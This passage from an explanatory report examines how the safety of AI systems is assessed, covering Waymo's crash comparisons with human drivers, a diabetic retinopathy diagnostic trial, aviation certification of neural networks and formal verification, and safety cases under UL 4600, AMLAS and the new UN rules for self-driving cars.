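Differences in speed limits, by contrast, favour Waymo in the comparison. Almost half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did, although the study excluded freeways. Fewer serious injuries happen on slow roads, whoever is driving. Nobody publishes how many miles the taxis and human drivers cover at each speed limit, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

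#### Company authorship

Waymo staff wrote most of the research behind the comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo lets anyone download its data. Outsiders can check the crashes against the reports Waymo must file with NHTSA, but they have to trust the company's mileage figures.

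Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by filtering the driverless-vehicle crashes rather than raising the human figure. They read the official reports on driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. For example, they excluded most cases in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, or all three discussed it. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes, including 64 that involved a Waymo operating without a human driver.

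That came to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60 to 75%). Crashes known to have caused injury were 81% less frequent (interval 68 to 89%). The judgements were subjective, and the narratives often lacked detail. In seven of the 64 crashes, the researchers could not tell whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

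The most sceptical comparison of the two sources uses Waymo's higher rate for its own taxis, 0.67, and the lower human rate from Teoh and colleagues, 1.49. Even then, the taxis have 55% fewer injury crashes. This check is crude because the cities and years do not match exactly, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but it seems secure that the taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

These results apply to one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

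#### Empty cars and changing software

About half of the Waymo taxis in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and that this measure does not depend on whether its taxi was occupied. An empty taxi does protect people in one sense, but human drivers get no credit for driving without passengers.

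The software is a harder problem, because the 271 million miles combine many versions. If a faulty update made the taxis no better than human drivers for a million miles before the company withdrew it, they would have about three extra injury crashes. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68, a change nobody would notice. Waymo acknowledges that it pools versions, and explains that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. It relies on other evidence to approve each new release.

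The general trend is reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's first comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the taxis' overall crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024.

#### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its taxis have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. For deaths and serious injuries combined, it reports a 95% reduction, with about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

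Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's taxis covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so over the same distance they would have had about one on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. By the $3/n$ rule, the taxis' true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate, so the absence of fatal crashes was very weak evidence of safety.

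Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's taxis had one or none over that distance, that would be a clear improvement, but two could still be luck. The taxis' record is clean only if it excludes crashes that were not their fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

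Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation gets around the shortage of miles, but the results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and they can't reveal fatal crashes that only a machine would cause.

### A trial with the answers known

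A clinical trial can avoid most of these difficulties. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018), by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, reports a 2017 test of IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A pivotal trial is the main study that a manufacturer submits to a regulator when seeking approval.

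The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, at ten primary care sites in the US. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course, and the program decided by itself whether each patient needed to see a specialist. A reading centre in Wisconsin separately determined the right answer from more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes. The developers had locked the software before the trial began.

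The goals, also fixed in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The main analysis included 819 patients.

| Reading centre's answer | Program flagged the patient | Program cleared the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No disease, or only mild (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised the program in April 2018. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82 to 91%, so the true figure could be slightly below the goal. The program met its goals but missed about one in eight patients with the disease.

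Road safety researchers can't run an equivalent trial of driverless taxis. Nearly a quarter of the patients had the disease, so 819 people were enough to measure how often the program missed cases or raised false alarms, but a taxi might drive tens of millions of miles before a fatal crash. The reading centre could determine the correct result for each patient, whereas no one can tell from an ordinary taxi journey whether a human driver would have crashed. Other drivers also react to what a taxi does, while a patient's retina stays the same whatever the program decides.

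One part of the taxi's task, detecting pedestrians, could be tested much as the medical program was. Researchers could freeze the software, collect new street images, have people mark every pedestrian and set a maximum miss rate in advance. This would show how well the taxi detects people but not how often it injures them. The medical trial has a similar gap, since it measured how many patients with damaged eyes the program detected, not how many kept their sight as a result.

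### Which human driver?

The UN's choice of a "competent and careful" driver as the benchmark was controversial even among supporters of the rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft neither described this driver's performance nor explained how a manufacturer could show that its system was as good. This is especially a problem in the US, where the law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own cars.

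The Alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because blocked sensors and the laws of physics make some collisions unavoidable. It would prefer a general test of unreasonable risk and measurable criteria for particular scenarios. The criteria would help, but "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than the standard of a careful driver, so the proposal partly replaces one vague standard with another.

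By contrast, a proposed amendment to the official guidance accepts that the standard is not a measurement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the amendment treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, taking account of national differences. They could use a model of a reference driver, criteria for good driving behaviour or both, and the guidance would not favour any method. This makes the rule workable, but two manufacturers could meet it using different ideas of what a competent and careful driver would do.

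An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, gives an example of a reference driver. When a car cuts in ahead, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. In the parked-van example, the automated car was travelling at 50 km/h and stopped just short of a pedestrian who came into view 20 metres ahead. The model driver, starting at the same speed, would have hit her at about 48 km/h.

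The model makes the human standard look easy to beat because it includes only the driver's reactions. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the van, and a machine that reacts faster could still be worse at anticipating danger. A manufacturer that chose this model would be comparing its car with human drivers on the part of driving where machines have the greatest advantage.

#### Better than average

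Crash statistics compare driverless taxis with average driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate than theirs does not make a driverless vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo's taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver, but their advantage over careful drivers could be smaller. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, the reduction would be 64%. If they had a quarter as many, it would be 29%. The taxis would lose their advantage only if careful drivers had fewer than about a fifth of the average number. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed part of this problem by comparing insurance claims. Over 25 million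 miles, the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

Some critics think human driving is too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". Americans tolerate roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, which no regulator would accept from an airline. But refusing to approve a car that would halve deaths, because it should prevent more, leaves people with more dangerous drivers in the meantime. The objection supports tightening the standard over time more than it supports keeping robotaxis off the road.

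#### New victims

A lower average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose driverless cars reduce deaths in a city from 100 a year to 40, but 10 of those 40 people would have been safe with human drivers. The cars have then saved 70 people and killed 10 others, whose families will not see the lower average as much of a justification.

Machines make mistakes that people rarely make. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over, whereas most human drivers would have stayed where they were.

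The mix of crashes has changed in Waymo's data too. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them, the other driver probably hit the taxi, since Teoh and colleagues found that the taxis very rarely hit the vehicle in front. The taxi may have surprised some of those drivers by braking when a person would not have. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, such as a collision between two cars swerving around it, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either.

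Counting crashes per mile can also miss people hurt in crashes that would not otherwise have happened. If robotaxi passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, the taxis add crashes even if they drive more safely than people do. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its taxis caused a net increase in crashes, but this is true only if the taxis replace enough human driving.

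Regulators could set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and children, so that a large safety gain for car passengers could not offset a loss for another group. But each group has fewer crashes than the whole population, so the evidence takes longer to collect. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes involving cyclists in 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had between two and three. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. After 271 million miles, Waymo reported nine injury crashes involving cyclists against 65 expected, but it publishes no such figures for children.

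## Verifying trained networks in aviation

Aviation authorities can't confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing, so they rely mainly on DO-178C, a standard for developing and checking aircraft software that both US and European authorities accept. It assumes that people wrote the software line by line. A trained network can pass one of the standard's strictest checks without anyone learning anything about the network.

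### How severity sets the work

Engineers first ask what could happen if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much checking the software needs.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
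| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The same software can have different assurance levels depending on what it is used for. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that identifies lamps by their electrical behaviour. It can serve the cabin lighting, at level D, or the emergency lighting, at level A. Nobody is in danger if it recognises none of the cabin lamps, because the emergency lighting is enough to see by, but passengers may have no light to escape by if it recognises none of the emergency lamps.

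At the upper levels, engineers divide each requirement into smaller ones until someone can write code directly from them. They also write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that nobody requested.

Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is below 150 metres and its wheels are up. Level A requires three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. Only the first should trigger the warning, and together the tests show that height and wheel position each affect the warning.

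A network's weights cannot be traced back to requirements, in aircraft as in cars. The coverage check also fails. A runway detector puts every image through the same arithmetic, whether the image shows a runway or a car park, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The check is meant to expose unintended behaviour, but in a network that behaviour comes from the same weights as the intended behaviour, so full coverage does not reveal it.

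### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's replacement, learning assurance, consists of planned actions to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the network performs well enough on new inputs.

Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. EASA's version has two Vs side by side, forming a W. The first V goes from requirements through data and training to checks on the trained network. The second V goes from installing the network on the aircraft's computer to checks on the finished product. The runway-detection aid would go through these steps roughly as follows.

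In the requirements, the maker describes who will use the aid, for what, and in which conditions. The terms differ from the car industry's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for the trained component. The operational domain might include approaches in light haze, which the operational design domain has to express in terms of the network's input, such as the contrast between runway and grass. The maker also sets a target, such as requiring the network to place each corner of the runway within two pixels.

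Before training, the developer decides which airports, seasons and sun positions the images must cover and how accurate the labels must be, then checks the collected images against those requirements. The developer also splits the images into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. It is safer to split them by airport, because if frames from one landing were in both the training and test sets, the test would partly repeat the training.

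The maker records the network's design and the training settings and software, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how a particular version was trained. EASA prefers makers not to rely on the training software being correct, so most of the evidence should concern the frozen network it produces.

**Generalisation.** EASA wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new images. If a finished network has an error rate of $\hat p$ on $n$ independent test images, then with 95% confidence its true error rate $p$ satisfies

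$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 50 errors in 10,000 images, the observed error rate $\hat p$ is 0.5% and the bound is 1.7%. (A tighter formula for rare errors gives about 0.6%.) But if those images came from only 40 landings, only the landings are independent, so $n = 40$ and the bound is about 20%. The bound also holds only if the test landings resemble real ones, so distribution shift can invalidate it. Bounds derived from the network's complexity are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

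Developers train the network on powerful machines, but it has to run on a small computer in the aircraft. To make it fit, they may store each weight less precisely. This can change a score of 0.501 to 0.499, which would change the network's decision if the threshold is 0.5. Developers have to show that the conversion did no harm. DO-178C still applies to the ordinary code that runs the network.

Independent reviewers who did not work on the data or the training check both. The maker also tests the installed network against the original requirements, on the hardware that will be used in flight.

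These steps would catch many mistakes, but they do not restore the lost traceability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The maker can't show which requirement produced an output, but can show that the output arose in conditions the system was designed for. This is a much weaker claim, because a reviewer can read a traced line of code and see whether it is right, while the network can get an image wrong well inside its declared conditions.

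Luettig and colleagues tried the process on their lamp network. They achieved the key objectives, but many others did not apply, because EASA wrote them with a human user in mind. They also tried an alternative backed by the US regulator, the FAA. It requires an argument that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the product behaves that way, and that anything extra in the product is harmless. Using it helped them find several reasons why their case might fail.

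### What is approvable now

EASA also sorts systems by how much they do without a person. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| AI level | What the AI does | At a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded approaches by weather |
| 1, assistance | Helps a person to perceive or decide | Outlines the runway on the pilots' display |
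| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilots supervise |
| 3, advanced automation | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands a drone that nobody is watching |

This scale measures autonomy, whereas the design assurance level measures the harm from a failure. A system has to be acceptable on both. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, at AI levels 1 and 2, and with a design assurance level of C or lower.

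The runway aid is only at AI level 1, but it could still be too critical for EASA to approve. If the pilots can see the runway and have other instruments, a misplaced outline might count as a major failure, which corresponds to design assurance level C. If they depend on the outline to land, the same error could be catastrophic. EASA could therefore approve the aid only where the pilots can manage without it.

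Until now, certification has considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. According to the same blog post, the draft guidance may change this by allowing a one-level reduction in the assurance level of a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Makers could gather the evidence by running the system in the background without letting it affect the flight.

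Another option is to rely less on the network. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify, and considers it impossible for now to prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". That means designing the rest of the system to contain the network's errors. Ordinary software could compare the runway aid's outline with the satellite position and a stored map, and blank the display if they disagree. Engineers could assure that software under DO-178C. But a map can't show whether another aircraft is standing on the runway, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also includes detecting that in its list of uses.

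### Rules still in draft

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024, gives guidance for AI levels 1 and 2 but is not definitive. EASA applies this guidance to individual projects through special conditions. The binding framework is coming in two stages.

The first stage, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA must carry over into aviation rules. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at AI levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

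A second proposal had not appeared by then either. It is due in 2026 and is meant to fit the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. This is a large job because EASA's plan for it, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling.

In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (software that reasons from stored knowledge).

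Makers also need a detailed standard that both US and European regulators will accept, as they accept DO-178C. A joint committee of engineers and regulators has been working on one since 2019, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only supervised networks that stop learning before they fly, up to level C. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but its progress page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December. Worked examples should follow in mid-2027.

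The FAA has started from particular products. Its first test case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as a successful pathfinder. (Cofer works for Collins.) The test case shows that the existing rules can accommodate a network, though in this case a wrong suggestion mostly wastes fuel.

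The FAA also has a more basic objection, that the draft standard concentrates on how makers develop a network and includes too little about the finished network. The agency wants makers to set requirements for the finished network's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and for how fully the data covers the possible inputs. Makers would then have to show that the network meets these requirements.

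The objection is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a poor network. Testing the product is also more feasible at level C than at level A. Major failures should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and showing this would take about 300,000 hours without one. A fleet running the software in the background could accumulate that many hours, but a few prototypes could not.

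### What a solver can prove

Tests sample a network's behaviour. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a chosen range at once. The engineer specifies a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unacceptable outputs $B$, and a program called a solver tries to prove that

$$f_w(x) \notin B \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

It either finds a proof, finds an input that breaks the rule, or runs out of time.

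Most of the difficulty comes from a simple operation. Many networks pass intermediate values through $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

To prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, a solver might first bound each part by 1, which shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is positive, the second part is zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is negative, the first part is zero and $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1.

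Each such unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can produce up to $2^{300}$ cases, a 91-digit number. A good solver uses bounds to rule out most of these cases in large groups.

#### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for verifying trained networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises whether to turn and how sharply. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for typical aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to imitate the table. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes.

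In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked the networks against ten properties. One required that the network never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, and the solver proved that this property held. Another required that if the two aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the network either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". The solver found a situation in which one network did neither, a mistake that random testing could easily have missed.

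ACAS Xu suits this method unusually well. Each network has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation in numbers. Engineers can also compare the networks' outputs with the correct answers in the original table, which the networks do not reproduce perfectly. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which also saves memory but guarantees that the compressed data are correct.

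Solvers have since become much faster. In 2024, the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for solvers, ranged from the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. For image networks, solvers usually have to prove only that the answer stays the same when pixels change very slightly. Solvers can also be wrong, and the competition deducts far more points for a false proof than it awards for a correct one.

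### From stable pixels to a safe landing

Suppose the maker of the runway aid takes 5,000 test images and proves that, for each one, the outline moves by no more than two pixels as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 levels out of 255. The proof covers only those images and brightness changes that small, so it doesn't establish that the aid is safe.

The proof does not show whether the outline was in the right place to begin with. A network that always draws the same outline in the middle of the picture is perfectly stable, so the maker still needs the labelled images and the ordinary accuracy test.

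The proof also does not extend far beyond the 5,000 images. A moment later the aircraft has moved, and a pixel that showed dark asphalt now shows a white runway marking, so its brightness may have changed by 150 levels. Because the proof for one frame does not cover even the next one, the maker has to make the same statistical argument as before, that the chosen images represent all the others.

Small, independent pixel changes are also a poor model of what goes wrong on an approach. Haze changes almost every pixel by a lot, but in a regular way. A more relevant proof would start from a clear image $x_0$ and mix in a uniform grey $g$:

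$$x(h) = (1-h)\,x_0 + h\,g.$$

The solver would then have to show that the outline stays in place for every amount of haze $h$ from 0 to, say, 0.5. This covers a much larger change with a single variable. But real haze is thicker towards the far end of the runway, so the result is reliable only to the extent that the formula matches real haze.

The network in the proof may also differ slightly from the one on the aircraft, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used these small differences to construct images that changed a network's answer within the range a solver had classified as stable.

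Finally, whether a two-pixel error is dangerous depends on what the pilots do with the display. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, an error of two pixels at a distance of three kilometres moves the outline about two metres sideways. The same error in the vertical direction shifts the apparent start of the runway by about 40 metres along the ground, because the aircraft views the ground at an angle of only three degrees.

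Such a proof is still useful because, for the images it covers, it rules out one kind of erratic behaviour and answers the FAA's question about sensitivity. It can't do for a camera what *Reluplex* did for ACAS Xu. Nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a runway, so the solver has no complete requirement to prove.

### Testing a closed box

The development of face recognition software usually gets none of this scrutiny. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory test the finished program's outputs, without needing to know how many weights it has or which photographs it was trained on.

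One reason is that testers can measure the product's error rates directly, whereas aviation authorities have to infer a product's reliability from how it was made. Suppliers probably also prefer to keep their training data private.

Closed-box testing is stricter in one respect, because NIST uses photographs that developers don't have. The maker of a runway aid normally collects its own test images and could, even unintentionally, favour conditions in which its network does well. But measuring outputs does little to explain a failure. The laboratory could show that the old Police National Database software produced more false matches for Black women, but not whether the training set had contained too few of them. An aviation assessor could check for a gap like that in the data records.

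An aviation authority could combine the two methods by reviewing how the maker built the network, then running the finished network on the authority's own recordings of airport approaches, which the maker has never seen.

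## The safety case and its use for driverless vehicles

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators increasingly ask makers of driverless taxis for one, because a regulator may have a taxi's development records, test results and crash statistics and still not know whether they justify letting it carry passengers.

A safety case contains claims, such as "the taxi stops within 20 metres from 50 km/h", and evidence for them, such as test results and calculations. It also contains an argument for why the evidence is enough to support the claims.

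A safety case includes an argument that test reports and compliance checklists lack. If a driverless taxi detected 4,999 of 5,000 pedestrians in a night-time test, the test report would include that result, and the checklist would have a tick beside "detection at night tested". Neither document explains why the result is a reason to trust the taxi on a street where nobody has tested it. The British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA proposed in its *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that makers submit this explanation to the regulator. They could then choose their own methods of assurance, as long as they showed that the evidence was complete enough to support their claims.

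### Pedestrians at night

The claim "The vehicle detects pedestrians at night well enough" is too vague to support with evidence. An engineer might rewrite it as "On lit city streets, in dry weather and at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle detects at least 99.9% of the pedestrians in or near its path before they are 30 metres away." The engineer would then divide this into smaller claims and find evidence for each. The figures below are invented.

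| Claim | Evidence | A possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty metres is far enough to stop | On a test track, the taxi stops within 20 metres | The street may still be wet after the rain has ended |
| The taxi detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians in the test | One miss in 5,000 recorded encounters, so the miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence | People marked the pedestrians on footage from the taxi's own cameras |
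| The recordings represent the city's streets | Lighting, clothing and ages match a survey of the streets | The recordings include only 100 children |
| The taxi stops carrying passengers if the street lights fail or it rains | Trials with the lights off and with sprinklers | One broken lamp leaves a dark patch that no trial included |
| The taxi runs the software that was tested | Version records | The maker updated the software last night |

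The most serious objection concerns the camera footage. If a pedestrian was too dark for the camera to pick up, the people labelling the footage probably missed her too, so the test did not count her as a miss. The maker could answer this objection by labelling pedestrians on footage from a separate thermal camera.

Children are also a small share of pedestrians, so missing some of them has little effect on the overall miss rate. If children are 2% of pedestrians, and the taxi misses 3% of them but no adults, its overall miss rate is 0.06%, which meets the 99.9% target.

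An assessor can also challenge the main claim. If 1,000 taxis each encounter 100 such pedestrians a night, the fleet could fail to detect 100 people in time every night and still meet the target. The maker therefore needs a further argument that the taxis rarely hit someone they detect late.

Even if every attack fails, small doubts add up. Suppose that an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and that the doubts are unrelated. The chance that all five are true is

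$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

A real safety case can have hundreds of claims, and the doubts are often related, so assessors rarely do this calculation. In 2017, NASA's Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. In practice, assessors have to rely on judgement.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and Waymo's framework

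UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle and how its maker develops and maintains it. It requires makers to have a safety case and to get it independently assessed. It also contains long lists of things makers might overlook, some of which they must address and others they can dismiss with a reason. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and does not prescribe particular road tests.

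The engineer Philip Koopman was the principal author of UL 4600. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a US congressional committee that the only viable way to achieve safety was for companies to follow their own industry's standards.

AMLAS, a method that the University of York published in 2021, covers only the part of a system that uses machine learning. Developers define what the trained component has to do in the vehicle, derive safety requirements for it, collect data, train the network, verify it and install it. For each stage, AMLAS provides a template argument that the developers complete with their own claims and evidence. In the night-time example, it would help with the claims about detection and the recordings, but not with the claim about braking distance. The university's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* provides similar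 templates for a whole autonomous system and its surroundings.

The developers of SMIRK, the emergency brake discussed earlier, used AMLAS and published their complete safety case. Anyone can therefore look for gaps in it, such as its exclusion of people lying on the road. But the developers trained and tested the network on simulated images, so the case does not show that SMIRK would work on a real street.

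Companies with vehicles on public roads publish less. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, explains how the company builds its safety case. The main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo considers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, from how it drives, and from running the service. It also reviews whether the argument covers everything the main claim requires and whether the evidence is strong enough. The paper doesn't include the safety case itself, so outsiders can assess Waymo's plan but can't challenge its evidence as in the table above. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, has published its list of claims but not the evidence.

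The wording of the main claim determines which harms the rest of the case must address. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a working group on automotive safety cases, covers only harm to people. A taxi that regularly ran over dogs could satisfy such a case if no person got hurt. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the UN rules' definition of other road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Other experts noted that the draft's scenarios already included animal behaviour, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

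### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum held two votes on the same rules for self-driving cars, because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no such recognition but includes the US, Canada and China. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), no country opposed the rules in the first vote, and 13 voted for them in the second.

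The maker must have a safety management system that applies during development and after the vehicles enter use, with regular internal and external audits. For example, an engineer who discovers that a driverless taxi fails to detect people in dark coats needs a way to report it to someone with the power to delay a release. An auditor can check whether this procedure exists and whether anyone has used it.

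In a safety case, the maker must set out claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. This includes showing that the maker has identified and dealt with the hazards.

**Tests.** The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

**Data recorder.** The UN rules require the vehicle to record safety-related data and protect it from tampering. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must explain how to interpret it. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's test car had kept detailed data.

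*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the maker uses the safety case to decide whether the system is ready for assessment, then gives it to the approval authority. Under Regulation No. 185, the authority assesses the safety management system, the safety case and the maker's tests, then runs its own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed explanation of the rules lets assessors choose these tests partly from the claims in the safety case. For the night-time case, they might choose a child in a dark coat under a broken street lamp. The authority can also demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

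In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching instructions for assessors, and vice versa, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

#### Legal status

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so, which would take 13 of the 62, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. (In June, UN News had expected this to take about a month.)

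The global regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country decides whether to put it into national law, and NHTSA explains that a country that can't do so must give the UN forum its reasons in writing. China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the text. The US voted for the regulation, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its own rules.

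Two days after the vote, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme called AV STEP (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Under that programme, independent assessors would have reviewed companies' safety cases and safety management systems. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and may include chapters on both. It is accepting comments until July 2027.

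### The argument for safety cases over fixed tests

A fixed test works well for brakes, because most brake faults affect the stopping distance. No list of tests can cover everything a driverless taxi might meet on an open road. In its 2022 rules, the European Union requires documentation from the maker as well as tests, citing the complexity of automated driving systems. The UN rules rely even less on fixed tests and set no numerical pass marks.

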